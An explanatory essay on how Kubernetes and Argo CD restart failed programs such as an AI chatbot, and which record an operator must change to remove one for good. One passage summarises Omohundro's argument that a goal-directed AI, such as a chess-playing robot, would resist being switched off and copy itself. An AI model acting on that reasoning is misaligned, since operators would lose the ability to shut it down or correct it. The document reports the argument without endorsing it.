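# Self-healing infrastructure and the persistence of AI services

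## How a cluster runs programs from a declared state

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs on a pool of machines. An operator records what should be running. Kubernetes repeatedly compares that record with what is running and corrects any difference, for example by restarting a crashed program or starting a new copy elsewhere when a machine fails. Engineers call this self-healing. The method does not depend on what the program does, so it works as readily for an AI model as for a web server or a database.

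Suppose a company hosts a chatbot this way, and an operator logs in to the machine and kills the chatbot's process, meaning the running program. Seconds later the chatbot is running again, because a separate program detected that a copy was missing and started another. The model took no part in the restart, and the same thing would have happened to a program that only prints the time. *Infrastructure persistence* is a convenient name for a program continuing to run, or returning after a stop, because of the software that manages it and not because of any choice the program made. Whether some AI models also act to keep themselves running is a separate question with its own evidence, and it is easier to judge once the ordinary machinery is clear.

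### The parts of a cluster

Kubernetes runs programs in containers. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (Burns, Grant and colleagues, 2016), an article by five Google engineers, uses the word "container" for the combination of isolation, which keeps a program from interfering with its neighbours on the same machine, and an image, the set of files that make up the application. The image matters most for the chatbot's return. A good image holds nearly everything the program needs, so any suitable machine can start the same program from it, and killing a process does not change the image.

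Each machine in the pool is a node, and the whole pool is a cluster. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a Pod, which is one or more containers that run on the same node and share a network address. A chatbot's Pod might hold one container that answers users and another that sends logs to storage. A program called the scheduler picks a node for each new Pod. Every node runs an agent called the kubelet, which starts the containers of the Pods assigned to that node and restarts any that fail.

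All of these components work from a shared set of records in a persistent store. They read and change the records only through the API server, a program that checks each request and applies the cluster's rules to it. Omega, an earlier internal system at Google, gave trusted components direct access to the store. In Kubernetes, every change goes through the API server, so permission to change a record there is also permission to change what the cluster runs.

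Each record, or object, has three parts. The metadata include a name, a unique identifier, a version number and labels. The *spec* describes the desired state, such as three copies of a Pod. The *status* describes the current state, which might be only two copies. Programmers who use Kubernetes mostly work with these objects rather than with machines. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* describes this as a shift in the data center's "primary key" from the machine to the application. In the cluster's records, the chatbot is a named entry with an image and a number of copies, and no particular process or machine is essential to it.

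### Commands and declarations

The operator who killed the process gave an imperative command, an instruction to do something immediately. Most people control computers this way most of the time, and it works well enough for a single program on a single machine. It works less well when something changes afterwards.

In *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, Arslan, an engineer at the database company PlanetScale, illustrates the difference with a database that he first runs by hand. He picks a machine that looks idle, node-07, logs in, and types a command that starts the database. If the process later dies, or the cloud provider takes the machine back, nothing restores the database. He then wants three copies, so he repeats the work on node-12 and node-19 and writes the machines' addresses into one another's configuration files. That setup breaks the first time the main copy returns at a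 new address. To avoid being woken at night, he writes a script that checks every copy every five seconds and starts any that is down.

Control engineers call the first arrangement open-loop, because the operator acts and assumes that the action worked. The script closes the loop by checking the result before each action. It also needs a standing description of what should be true, which the start command did not need. The command "start a copy" is finished once the machine has carried it out, but if the description says that three copies should exist, software can test whether they do at any later time. Declaring three copies twice still produces three, whereas giving the start command twice may produce two.

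Kubernetes supplies this description, and the programs that enforce it, as a general service. These programs are called controllers, and an operator chooses among them according to how long the program should run. Burns and colleagues list three kinds from the system's early years. A ReplicationController maintains a set number of copies indefinitely, which suits a web server. A DaemonSet puts one copy on every node, which suits a program that collects logs. A Job runs a task to completion and then stops. Whether a cluster keeps a program running therefore depends on which controller the operator chose. If an operator used a Job to run the chatbot's model over a batch of documents, the model would finish the batch and no controller would restart it. A ReplicationController or DaemonSet would keep the same image running until someone changed the record.

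Commands still work in such a cluster, which is why the operator could kill the process. Killing it changed the current state but not the declaration that a chatbot should be running, so the controllers started the chatbot again.

### The thermostat

Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a page of the project's documentation, explains this with a thermostat. The temperature set on the dial is the desired state, and the room's temperature is the current state. The thermostat turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to the set temperature. A controller does the same for part of a cluster. It reads the spec, observes what exists, and makes or requests changes where the two differ. This cycle, called the reconciliation loop, continues even after the two match.

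Killing the chatbot's process is like opening a window in a heated room. The room cools for a while, but then the heating comes on because the operator hasn't changed the thermostat setting.

Unlike a room with one thermostat, a Kubernetes cluster has many controllers, each with a narrow task, and most of them do not operate equipment directly. The Job controller, for instance, never runs a container. It sends requests to the API server to create or remove Pods, and other components act on those changes. The cluster may never reach a stable state, because work arrives, machines fail and controllers respond. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this does not matter as long as the controllers are running and can make useful changes.

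A larger difference is that a program can set the target. The Kubernetes autoscaler raises or lowers the desired number of Pods as demand changes, and another controller creates or deletes them. A spec therefore may not reflect any person's recent decision. Arslan holds that in good design, with a handful of exceptions, a controller should not write its own spec. This rule separates setting the target from pursuing it, but does not require a human to set the target.

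According to the Kubernetes documentation on self-healing, the system can restart containers, but someone has to deal with faults in the application separately. For example, if a chatbot crashes because of a bug, restarting it won't remove the bug.

### Earlier self-repairing systems

For forty years before Kubernetes, computer scientists had worked on systems that restore themselves. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, asked whether a group of machines, each able to read only its neighbours' states, could always return the whole group to a "legitimate" state. He called a system self-stabilizing if it reaches such a state in a finite number of moves, regardless of its starting state and the order of the moves. His first solution places N + 1 machines in a ring. Each holds a whole number from 0 to K − 1, with K greater than N. Machine 0 adds one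 to its number (returning to 0 after K − 1) if that number equals its left neighbour's. Every other machine copies its left neighbour's number if the two differ. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine can move.

Suppose three machines with K = 3 hold 0, 2 and 1. The second and third are both entitled to move, so the state is illegitimate. If the second moves first, the ring holds 0, 0, 1; if the third does, it holds 0, 2, 2. Either way, only one machine is then entitled to move, so the state is legitimate. The rules use only the current numbers, so recovery doesn't depend on how the fault arose. Kubernetes controllers also act on what they observe rather than on a history of events, but there is no equivalent proof that they will succeed, since there may be no machine left to run the program on. Dijkstra left aside whether the property mattered for robustness or "merely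 as an intriguing problem".

System administrators arrived at something similar from a practical complaint. "We dance for our computers," wrote Burgess (1998), in *Computer Immunology*, a paper that called for machines with something like an immune system. Mark Burgess, then at Oslo College, had already written CFEngine, a tool whose users describe what a computer should look like. The tool makes repairs until the computer matches the description, then does nothing. Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, compares this to a ball rolling into a well and gives it a short formula. Let *q* be any state of the computer, *q₀* the state that the policy prescribes, and *Ô* a repair operation. Then

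*Ô q = q₀* and *Ô q₀ = q₀*.

The operation takes any state to the prescribed one and leaves the prescribed one alone. This is a stronger requirement than idempotence, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. An operation that does nothing is idempotent, but it never repairs anything. One sample policy in the 2005 paper is that an email process should be running, which is the same situation as the chatbot's but with a simpler program. Burgess also calls a system healthy if it complies with the policy and sick if it deviates. By that definition, a mail server that someone has stopped on purpose is sick until the policy changes.

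In his 1998 paper, Burgess quotes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with obeying humans or keeping them from harm. He suggests reading "system" for "robot" and "user" for "human". He wanted systems to maintain themselves, but like Asimov, he ranked self-preservation below obedience.

"Self-healing" became an industry term soon afterwards. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's plan for computing systems that manage themselves according to administrators' goals. The name came from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. Policies would specify "what is desired, not how it is to be accomplished". In some ways the plan went well beyond what Kubernetes does. Its systems would diagnose a fault, find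 a software patch and install it, and their components would provide a service only if that was consistent with their own goals. A Kubernetes controller diagnoses very little and has no goals of its own to weigh against the spec.

Kubernetes descends directly from Borg, Google's system for managing its own containers. A program on Borg reports its health at a fixed address, and Borg terminates and restarts it if the report is bad. Omega followed as an attempt at a cleaner design, and Kubernetes was the first of the three that Google made for outsiders. It launched in the summer of 2014, according to The Next Platform (2016), a trade publication. Burns and colleagues write that all three systems share the reconciliation loop, which they valued for the same reason that Dijkstra's rings work. A controller that fails and restarts can pick up where it left off because it only needs to observe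 the current state.

### The argument that goal-directed systems have reason to stay on

According to a different line of thought, some machines will resist being switched off for reasons of their own. In its classic statement, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-protection. His example is a robot built to play chess, which chooses the actions most likely to achieve that goal. Because the robot can't play chess while switched off, allowing the switch-off scores very low by its own measure of success, and preventing it scores higher. The robot doesn't need a built-in fear of death to have a reason to stay on, only the goal and the ability to foresee how a switch-off would affect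 it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, holds that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, apart from perverse ones such as turning oneself off. He extends it to copying, since the robot has a reason to make copies of itself if they would mean more chess. A Kubernetes cluster may also hold three copies of a chatbot, but it does so because its spec sets that number.

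## How controllers restore a failed program

When one of the chatbot's three copies fails, controllers do the work of restoring it, and nearly all of them run the same short loop. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUBEDIRECT*, describe its steps as background to a faster version of Kubernetes for very short-lived programs. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
WATCH     whenever a relevant object changes, add its name to the queue

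repeat forever:
          name = next name in the queue
READ      desired = the object's spec
          current = what exists in the cluster now
COMPARE   if current differs from desired:
ACT           ask the API server for the changes needed
REPORT    write what exists into the object's status
REQUEUE   add the name to the queue again: soon if a request failed,
          otherwise after a longer wait
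```

The ReplicaSet controller, the successor to the ReplicationController, runs the loop that matters most for the chatbot. It watches for changes to the record that specifies three Pods and to the records of the Pods themselves, and it keeps local copies of both. When one of these records changes, the controller adds the name of the chatbot's ReplicaSet to its queue. Later it takes the name out, counts the Pods and requests any that are missing.

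### Working from the present state

The queue holds only names, so an entry doesn't record whether a Pod crashed, an operator changed the number of copies, or the controller has just started. The controller determines what to do from the state of the cluster.

A controller that counts Pods whenever a notice arrives can replace two dead Pods after a single notice, and a duplicate notice changes nothing. If each notice were instead an instruction, such as "a Pod has died, start another", a missing notice would leave the chatbot one copy short, and a duplicate would start one copy too many. Engineers call the counting design level-triggered, a term from electronics for a circuit that responds to the level of a signal rather than to the moment it changes.

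The controller can still miscount for a while, since its local copy of the records may be out of date. If that copy doesn't yet include a replacement Pod, the controller may request a fourth Pod. On a later pass it counts four and removes one. The Kubernetes API server also rejects an update to an existing object if the update includes an old version number.

Controllers can crash too, and they lose their working memory when they do. A restarted controller has no record of which earlier requests took effect, so it has to start again from the first step. Every action must therefore be safe to repeat. *Anvil*, a 2024 paper by Sun, Ma and colleagues on proving controllers correct, gives an example of code that breaks this rule. The controller manages ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate, and has to create three objects: a network service, a settings file and a group of Pods.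 The faulty code first checks whether the network service exists. If not, it creates both the service and the settings file, then moves on to the Pods.

If the controller crashes just after creating the service, on its next pass it finds the service and skips creating the settings. Every later pass does the same, so the settings are never created. The correct version checks each object separately, creates it if it is missing and updates it if it is wrong.

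Some actions are harder to repeat safely. As Qi and colleagues point out, the scheduler's choice of a node depends on how busy the cluster is, so it can choose a different node a second later. To deal with this, Kubernetes records the choice in the Pod's record and assigns each Pod a node only once. Termination is simpler because a Pod that has begun to terminate can't return to normal running, and a second request to terminate it has no further effect.

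### What a correct controller guarantees

The ZooKeeper example is awkward because the faulty controller never does anything forbidden. It just never finishes. Most earlier work on proving distributed systems correct dealt with safety, meaning that something bad never happens. Sun and colleagues needed a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually does happen. They wrote it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the future of a running system:

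∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

Here *d* is a description of the cluster, such as "three copies of the chatbot". The statement desire(d) is true when *d* is the current desired state, and match(d) is true when the cluster fits *d*. The box □ means "now and at all later times", and the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula requires that if the desired state stays at *d*, the cluster eventually matches *d* and keeps matching it. The outer box applies this requirement at every moment, whatever happened before, and ∀d applies it to every description.

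A controller violates the formula if it never reaches three copies, or if it reaches three, falls back to two and stays there. If someone keeps changing the target number forever, the formula holds trivially, because it only requires the controller to match a target that eventually stops changing.

Taken literally, the formula guarantees only one success, after the last change anyone makes to the desired state. But a controller can't identify the last change in advance, so it has to treat each one as final. In practice, it should therefore achieve any desired state that stays in place for long enough. The formula sets no limit on how long that is, so a controller that took a year to restart the chatbot would still satisfy it.

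The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A step that remains possible eventually happens. If a request is waiting at the API server, for example, the server eventually handles it. Logicians call this weak fairness.
- The controller may crash, and its requests may fail, any number of times, but at some point these faults stop.
- Other controllers eventually stop getting in the way. One of Kubernetes' own controllers often updates the record that the ZooKeeper controller also needs to update, and in principle it could win that race every time.
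- The unverified parts work as described. These include the model of the cluster, the interfaces to it, the proof-checking software, the compiler and the operating system.

Any proof needs something like the fault assumption, because a controller that crashes at every step will never finish anything. Faults in a real cluster never stop for good, but in practice the controller only needs a quiet period long enough to complete its work.

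Under these assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that the surroundings eventually settle, meaning that faults and conflicts end and the desired state stops changing. They also prove that once the surroundings have settled, the controller reaches the desired state from any starting point. For this second part, they show that any pass already under way will end, that a new pass will begin, and that a full pass from the first step will put every object right. They then combine these results using the rule that if P leads to Q and Q leads to R, then P leads to R. They also had to prove that leftover requests eventually clear the network, because a controller might crash just after sending a request based on an old desired state, and the request could arrive after the desired state had changed.

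In the ZooKeeper controller's proof, "match" means that the cluster's records contain the right objects, with the right contents, including the number of copies. It doesn't mean that three ZooKeeper servers are answering requests. Kubernetes' built-in controllers and the nodes still have to turn the records into running programs, and the proof takes their behaviour as given.

### What researchers have verified

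Sun and colleagues wrote and verified controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the log collector FluentBit. Each took about two and a half person-months and needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. They found bugs that extensive testing had missed. In the RabbitMQ controller, for instance, a naming rule could give two separate installations the same network service. The controller would then switch the service back and forth between the two installations' descriptions forever. Sun and colleagues had copied the rule from RabbitMQ's official controller, which had the same bug.

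They also ran conventional tests on the finished controllers. Nearly a thousand functional tests found one bug, in the ZooKeeper controller, and more than 850 tests with deliberate crashes found none. To gauge how much the guarantee covers, they looked at bugs that two earlier testing tools had found in 16 popular controllers. In 70 of them (69%), the controller never reached the desired state, a failure the formula rules out.

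These proofs cover one controller at a time and assume that other controllers eventually stop interfering with it. In *Kivi*, Liu, Lim and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the interference continues. They built simplified models of six common Kubernetes controllers and used a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events, to look for bad outcomes.

One of Liu and colleagues' eight test cases involves a cluster with two kinds of node. The operator has configured the scheduler to prefer one kind and to spread Pods evenly only where convenient. Another controller, the descheduler, removes badly placed Pods, and the operator has configured it to treat even spreading as a strict rule. The descheduler therefore removes some Pods, the Deployment controller requests replacements, and the scheduler puts them where the old ones were, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.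 Each controller follows its own configuration, and Liu and colleagues note that the controllers have no shared definition of the goal for the whole cluster.

Kivi found the expected violations in all the misconfigured cases, along with two previously unknown problems in the code of a Kubernetes controller. It checks small clusters first, on the hypothesis that any fault that can occur in a large cluster can also occur in a small one. In the tests, three nodes and six Pods were always enough. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, so a clean result doesn't rule out a fault in a larger cluster.

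Qi and colleagues modified Kubernetes so that some controllers send messages directly to each other. In standard Kubernetes, starting hundreds of program instances, called Pods, can take tens of seconds, and most of that time is spent passing messages through the API server. With direct messages, the controllers no longer have a single shared record of Pods that are still starting, so a crash may erase some of their information. This loss is acceptable because a Pod that is still starting has done no work and can be replaced by any other. Qi and colleagues used TLA+, a language for specifying and checking such systems, to verify that the modified design still converges to the desired state.

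I think the evidence is strong for a few individual controllers and partial for how controllers interact. None of these three results proves that Kubernetes as a whole will bring back a failed chatbot.

### Restarting a container

The quickest repair happens on the node itself. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Pod Lifecycle*, when a container exits, the kubelet follows the restart policy in the Pod's spec. The default policy, Always, restarts the container after any exit, including a successful one. OnFailure restarts it only after an error, and Never leaves it stopped. Operators usually run a program like the chatbot through a Deployment, an object that manages ReplicaSets and handles version changes. A Deployment allows only Always, so the kubelet would restart the chatbot even if it finished its work and exited without an error.

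The kubelet makes its first restart immediately. If the container keeps failing, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of 300 seconds. Once the container has run for ten minutes without a problem, the delays start again from the beginning. While a container is waiting to restart, it appears in listings as "CrashLoopBackOff".

There is no maximum number of restart attempts. A sample listing in the Kubernetes documentation shows a Pod that has restarted 200 times in two days and nine hours and still isn't working. The restart policy Never does not guarantee that a container will run only once. According to the documentation, the node can lose track of what has already run, for instance when its connection to the rest of the cluster is unreliable, and may then run the container again.

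The delays protect the node and the API server from containers that keep crashing. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to shorten the delays, estimates that if all 110 Pods on a full node were crashing at once, cutting the first delay from ten seconds to one could raise requests to the API server from about 550 to 5,500 every ten seconds. In the worst case the API server would stop responding, and a problem on one node would affect the whole cluster.

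Long restart delays are a problem for some AI workloads. In a training job spread over many Pods, one missing Pod can hold up all the others. If a network fault lasts long enough for the delay to reach five minutes, the container may sit idle for several minutes after the network recovers. The proposal introduced an optional setting under which the delay starts at one second and grows to at most one minute. Early Kubernetes contributors told the proposal's author that the existing delays were chosen for little reason beyond slowing down misbehaving containers.

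### Detecting a program that has stopped working

A crash is easy to detect because the process exits. The chatbot could also hang, meaning its process keeps running but stops responding. To catch this, an operator can set up a liveness probe, a check the kubelet runs at intervals, such as requesting a particular page from the program. If the check fails often enough, the kubelet kills the container and then applies the restart policy.

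A large model may take minutes to load. If a probe allows less time than that, the kubelet will repeatedly kill and restart the container before it finishes loading. The Kubernetes documentation lists failure to begin serving in time as a common cause of crash loops. Operators can use a separate startup probe to give slow programs more time.

Users may not notice while one copy of the chatbot is down. The cluster directs requests through a shared address and, according to Kubernetes, removes a failed Pod from the list behind that address, so requests go only to healthy Pods.

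Version 1.36 of Kubernetes also has a beta feature for restarting every container in a Pod together. A helper container can watch the main program and, if the program can't recover from a failure, exit with a code that triggers the restart. The Pod keeps its node, network address and files, which saves the time of setting up a new Pod. The Kubernetes project recommends the feature for workloads that take a lot of resources to move, such as AI training.

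### Replacing a Pod

A kubelet can restart containers only within a Pod that still exists on its node. If the Pod fails or is deleted, the ReplicaSet controller creates another from the same template. The new Pod is scheduled and started like any other, and its node may have to fetch the image first.

Kubernetes replaces Pods rather than moving them, although engineers often say that it moves or reschedules them. The replacement has a new unique identifier and may run on a different node. Anything in the old Pod's temporary storage is lost. With a DaemonSet, the replacement always goes to the node that lost its copy.

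Fetching the image can be the slowest part. In *From Fragile to Faultless*, Głąb and Bora describe running Kubernetes at City Storage Systems on Microsoft's managed service. Programs with images of 7 to 10 gigabytes sometimes failed to start for hours, and the error messages were little help. Głąb and Bora eventually traced the problem to one type of disk. Images that contain an AI model can easily be this large.

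### Losing a node

When a node fails, its kubelet usually fails too, so the repair has to start elsewhere. Nodes regularly report to the control plane, the central components that manage the cluster. If the reports stop, a controller marks the node as unreachable. Głąb and Bora found that the cluster then waited five minutes before evicting the node's Pods, after which the ReplicaSet controller created replacements on other nodes.

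The wait makes sense because the control plane can't distinguish a node that has lost power from one that has lost its network connection. The connection might come back in a minute. Programs on a disconnected node may also still be running, so starting a replacement can temporarily leave two copies where the desired state specifies one.

An extra copy of the chatbot does little harm, but an extra copy of a database can be serious, since two copies running as the same member of a group might write conflicting data. Kubernetes runs such programs through a StatefulSet, which gives each Pod a fixed name and its own storage. If one of these Pods fails on a working node, the controller replaces it. But Głąb and Bora found that when the node became unreachable, the controller didn't replace the Pod. The old Pod's record stayed in place with its phase as "Unknown", and the database ran with fewer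 copies of its data than it should have.

In one setup, custom controllers replace the Pods on unreachable nodes. One controller finds nodes that have been unreachable for more than five minutes, and another forcibly deletes the records of all their Pods so that new ones can start. This assumes that the old Pods have stopped. If a node has only lost its connection, deleting the records won't stop its programs, and the cluster could end up running duplicates, which the default behaviour is meant to prevent.

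### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot has three copies in a Deployment. Pods A, B and C run on nodes 1, 2 and 3, and each copy takes two minutes to load its model. Let *x* be the time the control plane takes to detect that a node has stopped reporting. The container in Pod A crashes, and half an hour later node 2 loses power.

| Time (minutes) | What happens | Copies answering |
|---|---|---|
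| 0 | The container in Pod A crashes. The kubelet on node 1 restarts it immediately. | 2 |
| 2 | A finishes loading its model. It is still the same Pod on the same node. | 3 |
| 30 | Node 2 loses power, and Pod B stops. | 2 |
| 30 + *x* | The control plane marks node 2 as unreachable and begins the five-minute wait. | 2 |
| 35 + *x* | The wait ends and the control plane evicts B. The ReplicaSet controller requests Pod D, and the scheduler assigns it to node 3. | 2 |
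| 37 + *x* | D finishes loading its model. | 3 |

The crash leaves the chatbot one copy short for two minutes, all of it loading time. The loss of the node leaves it short for seven minutes plus *x*, and most of that is deliberate waiting. Users can reach at least two copies throughout.

Small changes to the example give different results. If A's container had crashed again at minute 3, the kubelet would have waited ten seconds before restarting it. If power had returned to node 2 at minute 33, the kubelet there would have restarted B and the cluster would never have created D. If the model requires a graphics processor and neither node 1 nor node 3 has one free, D stays in the "Pending" phase until one becomes available. If the chatbot had run as a StatefulSet, B's record would have remained and the cluster would not have created D.

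### A test with an AI service

Pham and Gedikli (2026), in *Scalable AI Inference*, tested this kind of repair on a small but real AI service. Their model, a version of RoBERTa, classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. They ran one copy of it on a single node with K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes. While continuously sending it requests, they restarted the control plane, killed the software that runs containers, restarted the Deployment and terminated ReplicaSets and Pods.

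In the tests, 216 requests failed, all with the same type of error. Interrupting the control plane and the container software caused no increase in errors, perhaps because both came back very quickly. Errors rose sharply when the Deployment was first restarted and again when the Pod was terminated, because in each case a new Pod had to start before the service could answer. Each time, the service recovered by itself.

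The result confirms that the ordinary machinery works on an AI model just as it does on other programs, but it is weaker evidence of how well the machinery works. Pham and Gedikli don't give the total number of requests or the recovery times, so the 216 errors can't be converted into a failure rate or a length of downtime. They contrast the outcome with the service's previous set-up, which had to be restarted by hand, but they report no equivalent test of that set-up. They also couldn't test the loss of a node, because they had only one. The model takes up about half a gigabyte at most, so it loads far faster than a large language model would.

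### When repair fails or spreads the fault

Bugs in controllers are common enough to matter. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presented a tool that disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate. The tool found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. *Garen* (2026) analysed 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers worked from inconsistent information. Many remained unresolved, and developers had often rejected proposed fixes because they would slow the system or break compatibility with older software.

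A controller can also work exactly as designed and make things worse, if the design rests on a wrong guess about the cause of a failure. Microsoft Azure's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes in detail the best-documented case I know of, which is older than Kubernetes.

Azure ran customers' programs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. Each cluster of about 1,000 servers had a controller that restarted virtual machines on healthy servers when a server failed. Inside each virtual machine, a program called the guest agent had to create a security certificate before it could contact the server. The agent set the certificate's expiry date by adding one to the current year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist, so the agent failed to create the certificate and shut down.

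The server waited 25 minutes for a message from the agent, then reset the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures in a new virtual machine, the software treated the server's hardware as faulty, although it was fine. The controller took the server out of service for a person to examine and restarted its virtual machines on other servers. Each restarted machine needed a new certificate, which the agent could not create on that date. The new server then failed three times in the same way, and the controller took it out of service as well, so each attempted repair spread the fault to another healthy server.

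A threshold limited the damage. When the number of servers awaiting examination in a cluster reached a set level, the controller stopped all automatic repair and software updates there, and operators took over. The bug first occurred at 4:00 pm Pacific time on 28 February (midnight UTC). In clusters that were being updated, and so were creating many new virtual machines, the threshold took effect at 5:15 pm, after three waits of 25 minutes. Developers found the bug at 6:38 pm. At 6:55 pm Microsoft, for the first time, blocked customers everywhere from starting or changing programs, so that they wouldn't trigger the bug in more places. Most programs that already had several virtual machines stayed available, with less capacity.

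Kubernetes also limits the harm from repeated failure by increasing the delay between restarts of a failing container, but it never stops restarting it. Azure's threshold counted failures across a whole cluster and turned off automatic repair once they passed a certain number. Such a count can reveal a common cause that software checking one server at a time would miss.

People also made mistakes after taking control. By early morning the developers had corrected the agent and restored most clusters, but seven were stuck partway through an update and needed a different fix. The developers tested one on a single server without checking whether its virtual machines could reach the network. At 2:47 am they sent it to all seven clusters at once, bypassing the usual gradual procedure. The package contained an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine in those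 clusters, including those that had been healthy. Microsoft Azure didn't report all services healthy until 2:15 am on 1 March, more than a day after the bug first appeared.

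## Why a stopped program comes back and what removes it

Azure's controller made the 2012 outage worse because it misdiagnosed the virtual machine failures. The ReplicaSet controller in Kubernetes doesn't diagnose failures; according to the Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet*, it replaces Pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason". If an operator deletes one of the chatbot's three Pods because it has been giving dangerous advice, the controller detects two Pods where the spec sets three and creates a replacement, just as it would after a crash.

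According to Kubernetes' *Disruptions*, when a maintenance tool is about to evict a Pod, the control plane marks the Pod with the reason. A Job can use that reason to decide how to treat the failure, but the ReplicaSet controller creates a replacement either way. Even a record that a person had deleted the Pod wouldn't show that they wanted fewer copies, because operators often delete a Pod just to get a fresh one. An operator who wants fewer copies has to lower the number in the spec.

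The controller decides whether a Pod is missing by counting the Pods with matching labels, which are short tags in the metadata. If an operator changes the label on a misbehaving Pod to set it aside for debugging, the controller creates a replacement, although the original is still running. The controller can also count Pods it didn't create. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, two Pods running a small demonstration program have the label that a website's ReplicaSet looks for. If those Pods exist before the ReplicaSet does, it takes them over and creates only one more to make three. If they appear when three copies of the website are already running, the ReplicaSet terminates both immediately.

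### Deleting the chatbot one level at a time

Suppose the company keeps the description of the chatbot's Deployment as a file in a Git repository, which tracks every version of its files. Argo CD, an open-source deployment tool, compares the repository with the cluster and applies the differences. The company has switched on Argo CD's self-heal option, which reverses changes that someone makes directly in the cluster, and its pruning option, which deletes objects from the cluster once they are gone from the repository. The chatbot now has four levels: the file in Git, the Deployment, the ReplicaSet and the Pods. Each copy still takes two minutes to load its model.

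An operator starts at the lowest level and deletes one Pod. The ReplicaSet controller stops counting a Pod as soon as it begins to shut down, so the replacement starts loading while the old Pod is still finishing its last replies, and the chatbot briefly has four Pods.

Next the operator deletes the ReplicaSet, which by default also deletes its three Pods. But the Deployment manages its ReplicaSets, so the Deployment controller creates a new one, and that ReplicaSet's controller creates three new Pods. Every copy has to load its model again, so users lose the chatbot for about two minutes. This interruption is worse than losing one Pod, but it lasts no longer.

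Once the Deployment is deleted, nothing inside the cluster specifies a chatbot, so without Argo CD the chatbot would stay gone. With self-heal on, Argo CD detects that the cluster lacks a Deployment defined in the repository and applies the file again. By default it waits five seconds before doing so, according to the Argo CD documentation page *Automated Sync Policy*.

Finally, the operator deletes the file from the repository. Argo CD checks for changes every two to three minutes by default. At its next check, it deletes the Deployment because the repository no longer defines it, and Kubernetes then removes the Deployment's ReplicaSet and Pods.

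| What the operator deletes | What returns | What restores it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pod | A new Pod | ReplicaSet controller | Usually seconds, plus two minutes to load the model |
| The ReplicaSet | A new ReplicaSet and three Pods | Deployment controller, then ReplicaSet controller | Usually seconds, plus two minutes |
| The Deployment | The Deployment, a ReplicaSet and three Pods | Argo CD, then both controllers | About five seconds more than the row above |
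| The file in Git | Nothing | Nothing | Argo CD removes the Deployment within about three minutes |

At every level, deleting an object removes what it owns but leaves its owner in place. Kubernetes' *Using Finalizers to Control Deletion* (2021) demonstrates this with two empty records, a parent and a child. Deleting the child leaves the parent, while deleting the parent removes both. A surviving record above the deleted object still specifies it, and the controller for that record will create it again. A removal therefore lasts only if no record above the object both specifies it and has a working controller.

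If the ReplicaSet controller has stopped, a deleted Pod is not replaced until the controller restarts and counts the Pods again. Kubernetes can also run its control plane with redundant parts, so that another part takes over when a built-in controller fails. Breaking a controller therefore usually just delays the chatbot's return. An operator can prevent it by changing the highest-level record.

### When the repository is in charge

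Argo CD's self-heal and pruning options are both off by default. According to a table in KodeKloud's training notes, self-heal must be on for Argo CD to restore an object that someone deleted from the cluster, and pruning must be on for it to remove an object that someone deleted from Git.

With self-heal off, an operator who deletes the chatbot's Deployment might wrongly think it is gone for good. Automated sync still makes one attempt for each new commit, meaning each saved change to the repository. If a colleague committed a correction to some other file days later, Argo CD would apply the repository's contents again, including the chatbot's Deployment. With pruning off, Argo CD leaves the Deployment running after the operator deletes its file from the repository. With both settings off, as they are by default, the operator has to delete the chatbot from the repository first and then from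 the cluster.

Argo CD groups objects into applications. By default, even with automatic pruning on, it won't delete every object in an application, in case the empty result is a mistake. If the chatbot was the only object in its application, deleting the file wouldn't remove the chatbot unless someone had also allowed empty applications.

The repository may not be the highest record either. An operator might leave the file unchanged and switch off automated sync for the chatbot's application. That works for a standalone application. But a company with many similar applications may generate them all from a template called an ApplicationSet, and according to Argo CD, changing the setting on one of those applications has no effect. The removal rule applies to settings as well as programs, so the operator has to change the setting in the ApplicationSet.

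Unlike the kubelet with a broken container, Argo CD doesn't retry a failed sync of a particular commit unless someone has configured it to.

The rule covers only what controllers do. Git keeps old versions of files, so a person can restore the chatbot's file after it is deleted. The nodes may also keep copies of the chatbot's image for some time. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that by default a node deletes unused images when its disk fills past a set level, starting with the least recently used. The node won't run a leftover image unless a new Pod specifies it.

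### How a deletion reaches the running program

When the operator deletes the Deployment, its record disappears almost immediately, but other parts of the cluster still have to find and stop the Pods. They do this using owner references, entries in an object's metadata that give its owner's name and unique identifier. Each of the chatbot's Pods points to the ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet points to the Deployment. A controller called the garbage collector looks for objects whose owner no longer exists and deletes them. The identifier keeps it from mistaking a new Deployment with the same name for the deleted one.

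This is background deletion, the default. In foreground deletion, the owner's record stays visible until the objects that depend on it are gone, which makes it easier to tell when the work is finished. An operator can also choose to orphan the dependents, in which case Kubernetes deletes only the owner. If an operator deleted the chatbot's Deployment this way, its ReplicaSet and all three copies would keep running, and the ReplicaSet controller would still replace any copy that failed.

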